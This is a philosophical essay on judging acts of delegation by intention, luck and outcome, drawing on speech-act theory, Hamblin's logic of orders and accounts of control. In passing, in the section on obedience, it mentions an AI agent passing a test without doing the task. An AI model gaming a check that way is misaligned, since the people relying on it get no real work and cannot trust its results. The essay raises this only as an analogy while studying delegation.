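# When a delegation succeeds: intention, luck and outcome in judging acts of delegation

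## What it means for a delegation to succeed

In a delegation, one party (the delegator) gives another (the delegate) a task and the authority to carry it out. Managers delegate to staff, voters to representatives, and car owners to mechanics. When people say a delegation succeeded or failed, they may be judging how the delegator handed over the task, how the delegate went about it, or what came of it.

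Suppose Ruth has to fly to Lisbon for a meeting that may be rescheduled, so she asks her colleague Daniel to book the cheapest refundable ticket. Daniel books the team's travel every week and seldom gets it wrong. Ruth gives him the dates, explains why she may need a refund, and asks him to check with her above a certain price and to forward the confirmation. This is an example of proper delegation, which here means that the delegator is entitled to hand over the task, has good evidence that the delegate is reliable, gives clear instructions, and supervises as closely as the stakes require.

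Suppose Ruth instead stops the new intern in the corridor and says she needs something cheap to Lisbon on the ninth. She forgets to mention refunds, doesn't know whether the intern has ever booked a flight, and never looks at the confirmation. Either delegation can end well or badly.

| | Right result: the cheapest refundable ticket | Wrong result: a ticket Ruth cannot return |
|---|---|---|
| Proper delegation | Daniel compares the fares and books the right one. | Daniel compares the fares and books one that the airline's site lists as refundable by mistake. The airline keeps the money. |
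| Careless delegation | The intern clicks on the first fare in the list, which happens to be the cheapest refundable one. | The intern clicks on the first fare in the list, which happens to be non-refundable. |

Few people would dispute that the delegation succeeded when Daniel made the correct booking and failed when the intern made a useless one. The dispute is about the two mixed cells. One view, from the philosophy of control, is that delegation is an intentional concept, not an extensional one. Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020), a work in that field, devotes a chapter to the practice of delegation. On this view, luck does not make a careless delegation successful. The intern's click gave Ruth the ticket she wanted but no control over whether she got it. A bad result also does not make a delegation fail. Ruth delegated the booking to Daniel properly, and that delegation succeeded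 even though she is stuck with the ticket.

The two halves of the thesis are independent, so a case that supports the first does not, on its own, support the second. Even if everyone agrees about the unmixed cells, each mixed cell can still go either way, which leaves four positions. The full thesis equates success with proper delegation, and the opposite view equates it with the right result. Someone who thinks luck is not enough, but is reluctant to praise a delegation that ended in a useless ticket, will require both. The last and most lenient position accepts either one, though it is hard to think of a reason for it other than kindness.

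### The act, the performance and the outcome

The table sorts cases along two dimensions, but a critic of a delegation has three things to judge. The first is the delegating act, in which Ruth chooses the delegate, gives him the task and the authority, and arranges supervision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how to hand tasks to AI systems, defines this act as covering the allocation of the task, the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear specifications of roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and some mechanism for establishing trust, but does not include a good result. The second is the delegate's performance, which is what Daniel does with the request, including whether he compares fares and reads the conditions. The third is the outcome, which is the ticket in Ruth's inbox, however it got there.

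Formal work on organisations also distinguishes being in charge of a task from being able to do it. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018) defines the power of delegation as the capability to put an agent or a group in charge of a task. By this definition, Ruth has still put somebody in charge even if the intern cannot book flights. A good organisation meets a further condition. If the organisation as a whole can reach a goal, the chain of delegation has to end in agents who can reach it.

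Keeping the three apart matters most when something goes wrong, because the same useless ticket can come about in different ways. In the table the airline is at fault. Suppose instead that Daniel was tired and misread the fare rules. Then only the performance has changed, not the delegating act or the outcome. Or suppose that Ruth wrote "flexible" when she meant "refundable", and Daniel bought a ticket that allows a change of date but no refund. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the term "agency loss" for failures to which the conditions of delegation themselves contribute, and distinguishes it from ordinary error. On that usage, Ruth's mistake may count as agency loss, but the airline's does not. The second half of the thesis is easy to accept when the airline is to blame and harder to accept when Daniel is. It does not excuse Ruth when she writes the wrong word, because her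 instructions were not clear and so the delegation was not proper to begin with.

Luck can also affect a delegation at more than one point. Suppose Ruth briefs Daniel exactly as she should, but he doesn't bother to compare fares and clicks on the first one, which happens to be the cheapest refundable ticket on sale. The two halves of the thesis now seem to conflict. Ruth delegated properly, which should make the delegation a success, but the right result came by luck, which should not be enough for one. The conflict goes away only if the halves are about different things. Ruth's act succeeded as an act of delegating, but the way she delegated did not secure the ticket.

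### "She successfully delegated it" and "It was a success"

Ordinary language makes it easy to shift between these objects. In "Ruth successfully delegated the booking", "successfully" describes what Ruth did, while "the delegation was a success" usually describes the whole affair, including the ticket.

Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, give the first sentence a precise sense. They treat delegating as a speech act, an act that one performs by communicating, as one does in promising or ordering. Speech acts have "conditions of success", which in this theory are the conditions for performing the act at all. For a delegation that the other party is free to refuse, there are six:

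- the delegator intends that the delegate will perform an action so that some goal comes about;
- she thinks it possible that the delegate will perform it;
- she intends to let the delegate know that she is relying on this;
- she intends to let the delegate know that he has permission to act;
- she has the power and the authority to give that permission;
- before the delegation, the delegate was forbidden to act.

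In Longin and Nguyen's example, a car owner asks a mechanic to repair the car, and so gives the mechanic a permission that nobody else could give. That act is complete before the mechanic starts the repair. When the delegation is an order, it creates an obligation instead of a permission.

None of the six conditions requires the goal to come about, as Longin and Nguyen's logic confirms. They write $\mathrm{Choice}_i\,\varphi$ for "agent *i* has the chosen goal that φ" and $\mathrm{Do}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi$ for "agent *j* is going to do α, and φ will be true afterwards". The first condition amounts to $\mathrm{Choice}_i\,\mathrm{Do}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi$. Under one of their axioms, an agent that chooses an action of its own and is capable of it does it, but no axiom implies that *j* does an action of *j*'s that *i* chooses, let alone that φ comes about.

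So "Ruth successfully delegated the booking" is true on Monday, as soon as Daniel has the request. It is still true on Thursday, when the airline refuses the refund, although most people would then deny that "the delegation was a success". To that extent the dispute over the proper-but-unlucky cell is about words, because one side can have the first sentence in mind and the other side the second, while both agree on every fact.

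The speech-act sense is too easily satisfied to support the thesis, though. Ruth meets all six conditions with the intern as well. She wanted the intern to book a ticket, thought it possible, made the request, and had the authority to permit something that the intern could not have done unasked. In this sense she successfully delegated the task in every cell of the table, including the one where a careless request led to a useless ticket. The thesis needs a more demanding sense of the word, on which Ruth delegated the task *well*.

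Writers on management often use the word in roughly that way. EBSCO's reference entry on delegation lists clear communication of expectations, supportive oversight and constructive feedback among the essential components of successful delegation, all of which are things the delegator does. But the usage is loose. The World Economic Forum's *How to delegate successfully* (2015) quotes a company president who says successful delegation gives employees a chance to develop and learn new skills, which is a result, but not the one the instruction was about. In political science, Lupia and McCubbins (2000), in *Representation or abdication?*, contrast delegation that succeeds with delegation that becomes abdication, which many scholars expect when delegates have their own interests and delegators know too little about them.

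### Extensional, intentional, intensional

To evaluate a delegation extensionally is to check only whether the outcome matches what the delegator wanted. Ruth checks only the date, price and refund conditions on the confirmation. By this test, the intern's lucky ticket passes and Daniel's mislabelled one fails.

To evaluate a delegation intentionally is to judge whether the delegate aimed at the outcome and pursued it in the way the delegator intended. Daniel and the intern might get identical confirmations, Daniel after comparing the fares and the intern on the first click. Their results are equal under an extensional evaluation, which covers only the outcome, but can differ under an intentional one, which also covers how each of them reached it.

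*Intensional*, with an s, is a term from logic. A context within a sentence is intensional if swapping two descriptions of the same thing can make a true statement false. Say a coach asks Ben to call the tallest player on the team, who is Anna. "Ben called the tallest player" and "Ben called Anna" are then either both true or both false. But "The coach asked Ben to call the tallest player" is true, while "The coach asked Ben to call Anna" may well be false. The coach may not know who the tallest player is, and if somebody taller joins the team that morning, the request no longer concerns Anna. Reports of what one person asked of another are intensional, so it matters which description a delegator uses to set a task.

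The intensionality of delegation reports helps to fix what counts as a match between task and outcome, but it does not settle whether a match is all that matters for success. Delegators set tasks under descriptions, and descriptions belong to what people have in mind, but this does not show that success depends on what people had in mind. Somebody who cares only about results can grant that Ben's task was to call the tallest player and not to call Anna, and still judge success only by whether the tallest player's phone rang.

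### The case for judging by results

There are good reasons to count the result as part of a delegation's success. Ruth approached Daniel because she wanted a ticket. Even Longin and Nguyen, who leave the result out of their conditions for success, include the goal in the first condition, which requires the delegator to intend the delegate to act *so that* something comes about. IGI Global's *What is Goal-Delegation* gives a broader definition based on reliance, in which one agent may simply count on what another is going to do anyway, without the other knowing. Nobody gives an instruction in such a case, so much of what makes a delegation proper does not apply, and the natural question is whether the first agent got what it was counting on.

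The reasons people give for delegating also suggest that success depends on results. In *Are drones out of control?*, a GAEI post, Di Nucci gives the example of his bicycle lock, which guards the bicycle better than he could and leaves him free to work. In the models of legislatures and agencies in *Delegation* (2013), a chapter on political decision-making, the legislature gains by delegating because the agency's expertise lets it choose a policy better suited to the state of the world. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), summarising the economics of delegation, adds Dessein's condition that delegation is efficient only when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the delegator's. Similarly, Daniel's record matters to Ruth because it is evidence about tickets. The marks of proper delegation seem to get their value from the results they tend to produce, so it would be odd to judge success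 by the marks when we can see the results.

Another argument is that people delegate partly to save attention, as economists have long pointed out. Reading a confirmation takes Ruth a minute, but finding out how Daniel arrived at the fare might take her as long as making the booking herself.

These arguments are strong, but they do not quite establish the conclusion. Proper delegation is valuable because of the results it tends to produce. That leaves open whether a single ticket should decide if a single delegation succeeded. One bad result may sway our judgment partly through outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, as worse because of how it turned out. The argument from cost works only where the result shows what the delegator cared about. If the meeting goes ahead as planned, Ruth flies to Lisbon and may never learn whether her ticket was refundable.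 *Behavioural feasible set* makes the general point, citing Holmström and Milgrom, that prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to measure and to write into a contract.

In O'Reilly's *Learning How to Delegate as a Leader*, a software developer called Kurt describes a project with an impossible goal, no discussion, and no freedom to reach the outcome by other means. The boss was happy, but by then half the team had sent their résumés to recruiters. This seems to count against the results view, though a defender can fairly reply that half a team looking for other jobs is also a result, which the boss failed to count. But if "the result" can expand to include whatever was objectionable about how the outcome was reached, the results view no longer differs from its rival. Its defenders have to define the result as what the delegator wanted beforehand and keep to that definition. The intern's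 ticket is therefore a cleaner test than Kurt's project, because it harmed nobody and there is nothing wrong with it.

Permissions raise the same difficulty. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence*, a review article about people who hand tasks to AI systems, proposes that users judge a delegation by the quality and speed of the outcome and also by whether the system kept to the goals, constraints and permissions they had authorised. This describes how people judge, and they might be wrong to judge that way. Still, the standard seems plausible in Ruth's case. Suppose Daniel buys the right ticket but charges it to her private credit card without asking. Someone who judges only by results could reply that Ruth wanted a ticket and also wanted her card left alone, so Daniel delivered only half of what she wanted. But she never mentioned the card, and whether her request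 ruled out using it depends on how much an instruction implies beyond its words.

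## An order to shut the door: issuing, fulfilling and accidentally matching an instruction

Most acts of delegation include an instruction, and giving an instruction is different from getting the instructed result. Suppose Nora, who works beside a draughty corridor, tells her assistant Tom to shut the door. In speech act theory, as the philosophers John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken developed it, conditions of success determine whether Nora has given an order at all, and conditions of satisfaction determine whether what she ordered has come about.

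If Tom hears Nora's order to shut the door, nods and goes on reading, Nora has still successfully given an order, even though he hasn't carried it out. Conversely, suppose a visitor with no authority over Tom calls out "Shut the door!", and Tom, who hasn't heard him, shuts it because of the cold. The visitor gets the result he wanted without having given an order.

Longin and Nguyen also turn their six conditions for delegating into a formula. In the case of the car, let *i* be the owner, *j* the mechanic, α the repair, and β the owner's act of asking. The owner delegates the repair by request when the following holds:

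$$\mathrm{Do}_{i:\beta}\top \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Rely}(i,j,\alpha) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{CommInt}(i,j,\mathrm{Rely}(i,j,\alpha)\wedge\mathrm{Perm}_j(\alpha),\beta) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Power}_i(\mathrm{Perm}_j(\alpha),\beta) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Forbid}_j(\alpha)$$

The symbol ⊤ stands for something trivially true, so the opening clause means only that the owner is going to ask. The other clauses express the conditions in order: the owner's reliance, his intention to communicate it along with the permission, his power to give that permission, and the earlier prohibition. Only the condition that he thinks the repair is possible has no clause of its own, because it follows from the logic, in which an agent cannot want what it believes to be impossible.

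The formula depends even less on the result than the informal conditions do. The informal version of the first condition mentions the owner's goal of having a working car, but $\mathrm{Rely}(i,j,\alpha)$ abbreviates "*i* wants *j* to do α next", which omits that goal. No clause requires the mechanic to hear the request, since *CommInt* covers only what the owner intends to communicate. The only change in the world that the definition guarantees is that the mechanic now has permission.

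An order doesn't guarantee that the task will be done either. In Longin and Nguyen's example, a company president creates an obligation by ordering an employee to represent the company at a meeting with journalists. Longin and Nguyen use standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, in which obligations never contradict one another but people can fail to meet them. In this logic, "φ" doesn't follow from "φ is obligatory", so the president has delegated the task even if the employee never attends the meeting.

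### Delegating without telling anyone

Some accounts of delegation do not require an instruction. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi start from the idea that a delegator includes someone else's action in her own plan. In what they call weak delegation, she makes no request, reaches no agreement and exerts no influence. Suppose Nora knows that the caretaker shuts the corridor doors every evening at six, so she leaves hers open for him. She wants the door shut, believes that he can and will shut it in time, and prefers to leave it to him. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat these attitudes as trust. Nora goes from trusting the caretaker to relying on him when she makes it her goal that he shuts the door and she does not.

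In weak delegation, the caretaker need not know that Nora exists. Weak delegation can take place entirely in the delegator's head, so Falcone and Castelfranchi even allow a delegate that has no mind. Nora could presumably delegate the task to a spring on the door. In strict delegation, the delegate knows that the delegator is relying on him and accepts the task. He commits himself to her and intends to carry it out, and each of them believes that the other understands all this. The conditions for strict delegation still do not require that he carry out the task.

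In *Delegation and mental states*, Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007) formalised a similar distinction in logic. In passive delegation, the delegator wants another person to see to something and thinks he may do so whatever she does now. In active delegation, she believes he will not do it unless she intervenes. Lorini and colleagues prove that an active delegator intends the other person to see to it and a passive delegator does not. Their proof relies on a definition of intention that requires wanting something and believing that it depends on one's own intervention, so nobody can intend the sun to rise. Similarly, Nora wants the caretaker to make his round but does not intend him to.

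In a footnote, Lorini and colleagues call delegation "intrinsically an intentional notion". This is a different claim from the thesis about luck and bad results. They were objecting to logics of delegation that leave out beliefs, goals and intentions. Every clause of their own two definitions is about what the delegator believes or prefers, so a delegation can exist while the door stays open. The definitions don't address whether such a delegation has failed. They also make delegating oddly easy. No clause of active delegation mentions anything the delegator does, so Nora can actively delegate shutting the door to Tom before she speaks. She only has to want him to shut it and believe that he won't unless she steps in.

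How closely an outcome can match a task also depends on how much of the task the delegator specifies. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat a task as a pair, an action together with its result. A delegator may fix the whole action in advance, or she may name only the result and leave the delegate to work out the rest, which they call open delegation. Often she has no choice, because only the delegate has the local and up-to-date knowledge that the job needs. But a delegate with discretion can also depart from her words on purpose, and Falcone and Castelfranchi classify the ways in which he might do so to help her. If Nora wants the door shut because of the draught, Tom might respond in any of these ways:

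| Kind of help | What Tom does |
|---|---|
| Literal help | He shuts the door. |
| Overhelp | He shuts the door and the window as well. |
| Critical help | He stops the draught in another way, by shutting the outer door that lets the wind in. |
| Critical overhelp | He shuts the outer door instead and fixes the loose latch that keeps letting it swing open. |
| Hyper-critical help | He leaves everything open because he has noticed a smell of gas. |

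In the last row, Tom neither does what Nora asked nor brings about the result she asked for, yet she has no reason to complain. This somewhat supports the idea that an unsatisfied order is not always a failed delegation. But it isn't quite the example needed for the second half of the thesis, because Nora is better off than if Tom had obeyed, while Ruth, with her useless ticket, is worse off.

The spring raises the question of whether anyone can delegate to a machine. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) gives grounds for saying no. Calderonio imagines an automated car factory where a person presses a button at the start of each production cycle and robots do everything else. In one version, the cycle runs as planned. In another, a part is missing, and instead of halting, the robots make a substitute out of other parts and produce a car that works but differs from the blueprint.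 Calderonio denies that the robots decided to adapt, since they only executed a program. He argues that a machine needs an external input to start and cannot object to it, whereas a complex organism can choose whether to respond to an input. If delegating means giving a task to somebody who could refuse it, then the person who presses the button activates the robots but does not delegate to them.

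That premise is plausible for requests. On Longin and Nguyen's account, a request-based delegation can be refused and creates a permission, and it is hard to see what permitting a factory to do something would mean. The premise is less plausible for orders, which they count as delegation even though the delegate has no option of refusing. A defender could reply that the employee is still *able* to stay away from the meeting, while the factory cannot ignore the button. Language models seem to be an awkward case for this reply, since they now decline some requests. On Calderonio's view, though, a refusal would presumably be one more execution of a program.

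Even if the argument works, it does not determine how to judge results. Whoever pressed the button can still compare the car with the blueprint and decide whether a working car with a makeshift part is what she wanted. But if the robots aim at nothing, she loses part of the intentional evaluation, because she can ask whether she was right to press the button but not whether the robots aimed at the right thing.

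### When the wind shuts the door

The philosopher Charles Hamblin, author of *Imperatives* (1987), distinguished two ways to satisfy an order. Reed and Norman (2007), in *A formal characterisation of Hamblin's action-state semantics*, express his distinction in a logic of action. Extensional satisfaction requires only that the ordered thing comes about, so an order to shut the door is satisfied however the door comes to be shut. Wholehearted satisfaction also requires the person who received the order to follow a plan that secures that result.

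In Hamblin's model, a possible world is a series of states linked by events. Some events are deeds, which a particular person performs, and others are happenings, such as a gust of wind. A strategy tells Tom what to do at each moment, given everything that has happened so far. Write $W_i$ for the set of worlds in which order *i* is extensionally satisfied, and $W_{\mathrm{strat}}(x,q)$ for the set of worlds in which person *x* does whatever strategy *q* prescribes. Then *q* is a strategy for the order if and only if

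$$W_{\mathrm{strat}}(x,q) \subseteq W_i$$

In Nora's case, this means the door ends up shut in every world where Tom keeps to the plan. A model with four worlds is enough to show how the definition works. Tom either pushes the door or waits, and the wind either blows or doesn't.

| | The wind blows | The air is still |
|---|---|---|
| Tom pushes | The door shuts. | The door shuts. |
| Tom waits | The door shuts. | The door stays open. |

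The order is extensionally satisfied in three of the four worlds. If Tom pushes, he is in one of the two worlds in the top row, and the door shuts in both, so pushing is a strategy for the order. If he waits, he may be in the bottom right-hand world, where the door stays open, so waiting is not a strategy for it. Waiting is still not a strategy on a day when the wind blows the door shut. Nora gets what she ordered, but Tom has not satisfied the order wholeheartedly, because his plan did not rule out an open door.

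Nobody plans in full detail, so Hamblin lets people hold a partial strategy, which is a set of strategies that all ensure the order is carried out. Tom can decide to push the door without deciding which hand to use. He satisfies the order wholeheartedly if, at every moment after Nora gives it, he has a partial strategy for it and does one of the deeds that this strategy allows. If Tom forgets the order and leans on the door while talking on the phone, his push still ensures that the door shuts, but he does not satisfy the order wholeheartedly because he has no plan to shut it. An observer who recorded every state, deed and happening could not tell this from a wholehearted push. In a similar example from Reed and Norman, a manager tells somebody to make sure that a report is on her desk, and another person completes it without his knowledge. The report is there, but he is not responsible for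 fulfilling the order.

The definition has a less expected result when Tom has time to wait. Suppose he plans to wait a minute for the wind to shut the door, then push it himself if it is still open. This plan is a strategy for the order because it ensures that the door ends up shut. If the wind shuts the door within the minute, then by the definition Tom has satisfied the order wholeheartedly, though he never touched the door. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, quote a passage from Hamblin that suggests otherwise. Hamblin denies that satisfaction is wholehearted if we can say that the result "only came about by accident" or that "It would have come about anyway". Tom's waiting fails this test, and so does an energetic push on a windy day, since the wind would have shut the door without him.

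The definition requires a plan that would have secured the result, whereas Hamblin's remark requires the delegate to have made a difference. The definition seems the better guide for judging a delegation. Nora gave the order so that she could count on the door being shut, and because Tom was ready to push it, she could count on that whether or not the wind shut it first.

### Postponement and a jammed hinge

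If Tom adopts one strategy for the order and keeps to it, the actual world is in $W_{\mathrm{strat}}(x,q)$, which is a subset of $W_i$. The door therefore ends up shut, so wholehearted satisfaction entails extensional satisfaction.

This argument has one gap. Suppose Nora sets no deadline and Tom always plans to push the door a minute from now. At every moment "wait now and push in a minute" is a strategy for the order, and Tom does what it prescribes for the present, which is to wait. If no wind shuts the door, it stays open for ever, yet the definition, taken literally, counts Tom as wholehearted throughout. A deadline would exclude this endless postponement, as does extensional satisfaction, which Reed and Norman add as a separate condition in their formal version. That version still needs an explicit restriction on time, because it counts the order as extensionally satisfied if the door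 is shut at any point in the history of the world, including the week before Nora spoke.

With these repairs, Hamblin's distinction supports the first half of the thesis, at least as a claim about the delegate, because luck is not enough for wholehearted satisfaction. The distinction does not support the second half, because nobody can wholeheartedly satisfy the order while the door is open. If the hinge jams and Tom pushes as hard as he can without moving the door, he has not wholeheartedly satisfied the order. In the passage that Norman and Reed quote, Hamblin observes that when extensional satisfaction is lacking we sometimes say "it wasn't his fault" or "He did everything he could". But these are excuses, which people make only when something has gone wrong.

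The definition also has a problem when the hinge works. If the model contains even one world in which Tom pushes and the door sticks, pushing is no longer a strategy for the order. Tom then fails to satisfy the order wholeheartedly even when he pushes and the door closes. Almost any plan can fail somehow, so under this definition almost no one would ever satisfy an order wholeheartedly.

One could keep the strict definition and leave unlikely worlds out of the model. Hamblin distinguished between logically and physically possible worlds, but this helps only a little, because a jammed hinge is physically possible. Alternatively, one could require the plan to work in nearly all worlds. Wholehearted satisfaction would then be close to reliability, but it would no longer entail extensional satisfaction, since Tom could adopt a good enough plan, carry it out faithfully and still fail to shut the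 door. Whether Hamblin's framework can accommodate the second half of the thesis depends on whether a plan must guarantee its result, a standard few real delegations could meet, or only make it very likely.

### From the delegate's plan to the delegator's responsibility

Everything in Hamblin's distinction is about Tom, whereas the thesis is about Nora. Norman and Reed connect the two in a logic of responsibility. They write $S_xA$ for "*x* is responsible for achieving the state of affairs *A*" and $T_x\alpha$ for "*x* is responsible for the performance of the action α". Responsibility for an action does not require doing it oneself, so Nora can be responsible for the shutting of a door that Tom shuts. Two of their axioms matter most here:

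$$S_xA \to A \qquad\qquad S_xS_yA \to S_xA$$

Under the left-hand axiom, if somebody is responsible for achieving something, then it is the case. The right-hand axiom follows a legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which means roughly that whoever acts through another acts himself. Let *A* be the state in which the door is shut, and suppose Nora is responsible for Tom's being responsible for achieving *A*. By the left-hand axiom, Tom is responsible for achieving *A*, and by the same axiom again, the door is shut. By the right-hand axiom, Nora is also responsible for achieving *A*. It also follows that if the door is open, neither of them is responsible for achieving *A*, and Nora has not achieved anything through Tom.

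Delegated achievement therefore depends on the result, while an obligation, as the journalists' meeting showed, does not. This does not by itself refute the second half of the thesis. The operator $S_x$ works like "saw to it that", and nobody sees to it that a door is shut if the door is open. When Nora gives the order, Tom also takes on a commitment to her, which Norman and Reed represent separately. The commitment exists before he moves, and he can fail to keep it. A defender of the thesis can accept both axioms and still hold that delegating well means creating the right commitment with the right person, whatever the result.

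The logic helps less with the first half than it might seem. Norman and Reed add a rule that derives the delegator's responsibility from Hamblin's notion of wholehearted satisfaction. If Tom wholeheartedly satisfies Nora's order to be responsible for an action, then Nora is responsible for Tom's being responsible for it, and so is responsible for the action too. When Tom waits without a plan and the wind shuts the door, he does not satisfy the order wholeheartedly, so the rule does not apply and to this extent excludes luck.

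But the rule has no condition on how Nora chose Tom, whether she had evidence that he was reliable, or whether she checked on him. In Ruth's case, both the request and the click were careless, and because of the click, Norman and Reed's rule would not make her responsible for the right booking. Now suppose that the intern happened to be thorough, guessed that Ruth might need a refund, and compared every fare. Ruth would have asked just as carelessly, but the rule would make her fully responsible for the booking. The rule therefore excludes luck in the delegate's performance but not in the act of delegating, where excluding it matters most to the thesis.

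A related problem arises when the delegator addresses a group. "Someone shut the door!" is one of Norman and Reed's examples, and they work through another in which Alice and John receive an instruction that at least one of them should prepare a presentation. On a simple reading, the instruction requires that Alice is responsible for preparing it or that John is. If Alice does all the work, John has done everything the instruction required of him by doing nothing. Norman and Reed prefer a stronger reading, on which each of them is responsible for its being the case that at least one of them prepares it:

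$$S_{\mathrm{Alice}}(S_{\mathrm{Alice}}P \vee S_{\mathrm{John}}P) \;\wedge\; S_{\mathrm{John}}(S_{\mathrm{Alice}}P \vee S_{\mathrm{John}}P)$$

John now has to take account of what Alice is doing, and a finished presentation does not absolve him if he never thought about it. In that case, Alice's hard work is, from his point of view, much like wind that happens to blow the door shut.

Norman and Reed also consider a bad result, in which a mental health consultant releases a patient from a closed ward and the patient goes home and murders his family. The consultant did not delegate the murders, but the case tests how far responsibility should pass from one person to another over time. One candidate axiom makes the consultant responsible for the possibility of the murders, while a stronger one makes it possible that he will be responsible for the murders themselves. Norman and Reed reject the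 stronger axiom as too harsh for many social systems, and think courts would reject it too. Under the weaker axiom, whether the consultant is to blame depends on further facts, such as what he could foresee when he signed the release. The same approach suits a delegator whose delegate goes wrong. The bad result is a reason to examine what she did, but she may not be to blame.

### Obeying an instruction without following it

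Delegators can make the manner of acting part of the order. In Norman and Reed's account, an order that forbids passing the task on requires the delegate to be responsible for the action and not to be responsible for anybody else's being responsible for it. If Nora tells Tom to shut the door himself and he sends a colleague, he has not satisfied the order even extensionally. Ruth could likewise have told Daniel not to use her private credit card. But delegators can specify only what they think of in advance, and Ruth had no reason to think of the card.

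Wording also matters in a simpler way. Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, represents the content of an order or request as a pair of incompatible propositions, one true if it is satisfied and the other true if it is violated. For "Shut the door!", the first proposition might be "the door is shut" or "Tom shuts the door". The wind can satisfy the order as well as Tom can if the proposition is "the door is shut". If it is "Tom shuts the door" and the wind shuts it first, Tom violates the order unless he opens the door and shuts it again. Reed and Norman distinguish orders to achieve a state from orders to perform an action for much the same reason. Nora, who only wants to be warm, probably has the state in mind. An instructor teaching a recruit to shut a watertight door has the action in mind, and would not accept the wind shutting it instead.

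Someone given a conditional order can also avoid it, in Vranas's term, without satisfying or violating it. Vranas takes an example from Hamblin, "if you meet her, warn her", and imagines a man who stays away from the woman because he does not want to warn her. He has not satisfied the order, since he gave no warning, or violated it, since he never met her. Vranas defines obedience as nonviolation, so this man obeys, although Vranas does not claim that the definition captures everyday usage. Nobody can avoid an unconditional order in this sense, so obeying one is the same as satisfying it.

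Vranas's definition, unlike Hamblin's, has no clause about plans or motives. If Nora says "if the door is still open at six, shut it" and the wind shuts it at five, Tom has obeyed by Vranas's definition without doing anything. But adding Hamblin's condition would not exclude every empty kind of obedience. The man who dodges the meeting does have a plan for not violating the order, because he cannot violate it as long as he stays away. He obeys by design rather than luck, yet the woman still gets no warning. Explaining what is wrong with his obedience requires looking at the order's purpose, as it does when an AI agent passes a test without doing the task.

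Another of Vranas's examples shows that people can obey an instruction without having it in mind. An exam has six questions and three instructions:

- answer exactly three of the six questions;
- do not answer both question 3 and question 5;
- answer at least one even-numbered question.

The third instruction is redundant. There are only three odd-numbered questions, and a student who obeys the second instruction can answer at most two of them, so at least one of the three answers must be to an even-numbered question. A student who follows the first two instructions and never reads the third will still obey it. This is not luck by Hamblin's standard, since every way of carrying out the plan includes an even-numbered question.

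Another student reads only the first instruction and picks three questions at random. Of the 20 possible choices, only the combination of questions 1, 3 and 5 has no even number, so this student will very probably obey the third instruction as well, but the plan doesn't guarantee it. Neither student is trying to comply with the third instruction, but the examiner can be certain that the first student will.

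## A navigator who guesses the route: luck and control

Hamblin's definition of wholehearted satisfaction requires a plan that cannot fail. Most philosophical accounts of control require less. On these accounts, someone controls a thing if she can reliably bring about what she aims at, even if she occasionally fails.

Suppose Helen is the captain of a cargo ship that calls at an estuary port. Two channels lead to the harbour, but only one is deep enough on any given voyage, and shifting sand often changes which one. Helen is busy running the ship, so she leaves the choice of channel to a navigator. Peter compares recent depth soundings with the tide tables, and would choose correctly on 95 of 100 similar voyages. Victor tosses a coin, and would choose correctly on 50. Helen knows Peter's record but has never asked how Victor decides. On today's voyage, Peter would choose the wrong channel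 and run the ship onto a sandbank, while Victor would bring it safely into port.

If Peter's errors are independent of Victor's coin, Peter is wrong and Victor right, as they are today, on only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 of voyages, or one in 40. But these are the voyages that test the thesis. If only the result matters, Helen does better today with Victor. If the thesis is right, she has control only with Peter, even though his route leaves her ship stuck and Victor's gets it to port.

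### Giving control away to gain it

Di Nucci's work on control comes close to the thesis but does not quite reach it. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, quote his claim from *The Control Paradox* that "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". In his GAEI post he argues that delegating control normally increases it, whether the delegate is a person or a system. He compares this to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls choosing not to choose. Someone who lets an expert choose for her has still made a choice, and often gets a better result than she would have alone. Similarly, Di Nucci argues, someone who hands a task to a better-placed delegate still controls it, though not directly or consciously. Helen cannot watch the engine, the crew and the soundings at once, so she has more control over reaching port with Peter than without him.

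This explains why delegation pays. In the post, Di Nucci does not discuss lucky successes or careful delegations that fail, and it takes several more premises to get from his claim to the thesis:

1. People delegate to gain control over something, because the delegate is in a better position to bring it about.
2. To control something is to be able to bring it about reliably, and getting it once does not show that one can.
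3. Whether a delegator has this ability does not depend on how any single occasion turns out.
4. A delegation succeeds if and only if it gives the delegator the control that she delegated to gain.
5. Therefore, a right result reached by luck does not make a delegation successful, and a wrong result does not make it fail.

Only premise 1 is Di Nucci's, and he qualifies it with "normally". *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* gives a reason for the qualification. An avatar is a digital or robotic figure that stands in for a person. Users of older avatars controlled them directly and could predict what they would do. The paper argues that using a language model to generate the avatar's output disrupts this control, even if the user operates the avatar in real time. Someone who delegates to such an avatar may therefore give up control without getting more in return, as Helen does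 with Victor. A defender of the thesis can accept this, since premise 4 counts a delegation as successful only if the control materialises.

Someone who judges by results will reject premise 4. He will say that Helen wanted to reach port and that control was only a means to that. The reply is that nobody could offer Helen a guaranteed arrival when she appointed a navigator. She could have a 95 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance, and she took the better one. This is a good defence of Helen's decision, but it does not show that the word "success" describes the decision rather than the voyage.

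Van de Poel and Sand defend something like both halves of the thesis, though they are writing about responsibility. They start from the philosopher Robert Goodin's view that someone responsible for X has to see to it that X, and that it is "not enough that X occurs". She must satisfy herself that some process will bring X about, check occasionally that it is still working, and change or replace it if it isn't. Helen does all this if she knows Peter's record, looks over his calculations now and then, and is ready to take him off the job. If the ship arrives because of Victor's coin, Helen has not seen to it that it arrives.

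For the other half, van de Poel and Sand describe the director of a public transport company, who hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and has a system for maintaining them. A storm or a terrorist attack may still harm the passengers. If that happens, they argue, the director has still fulfilled her responsibility for the passengers' safety. Norman and Reed's axiom about achievement does not rule this out, because van de Poel and Sand are describing an obligation, which the director can meet without achieving its aim.

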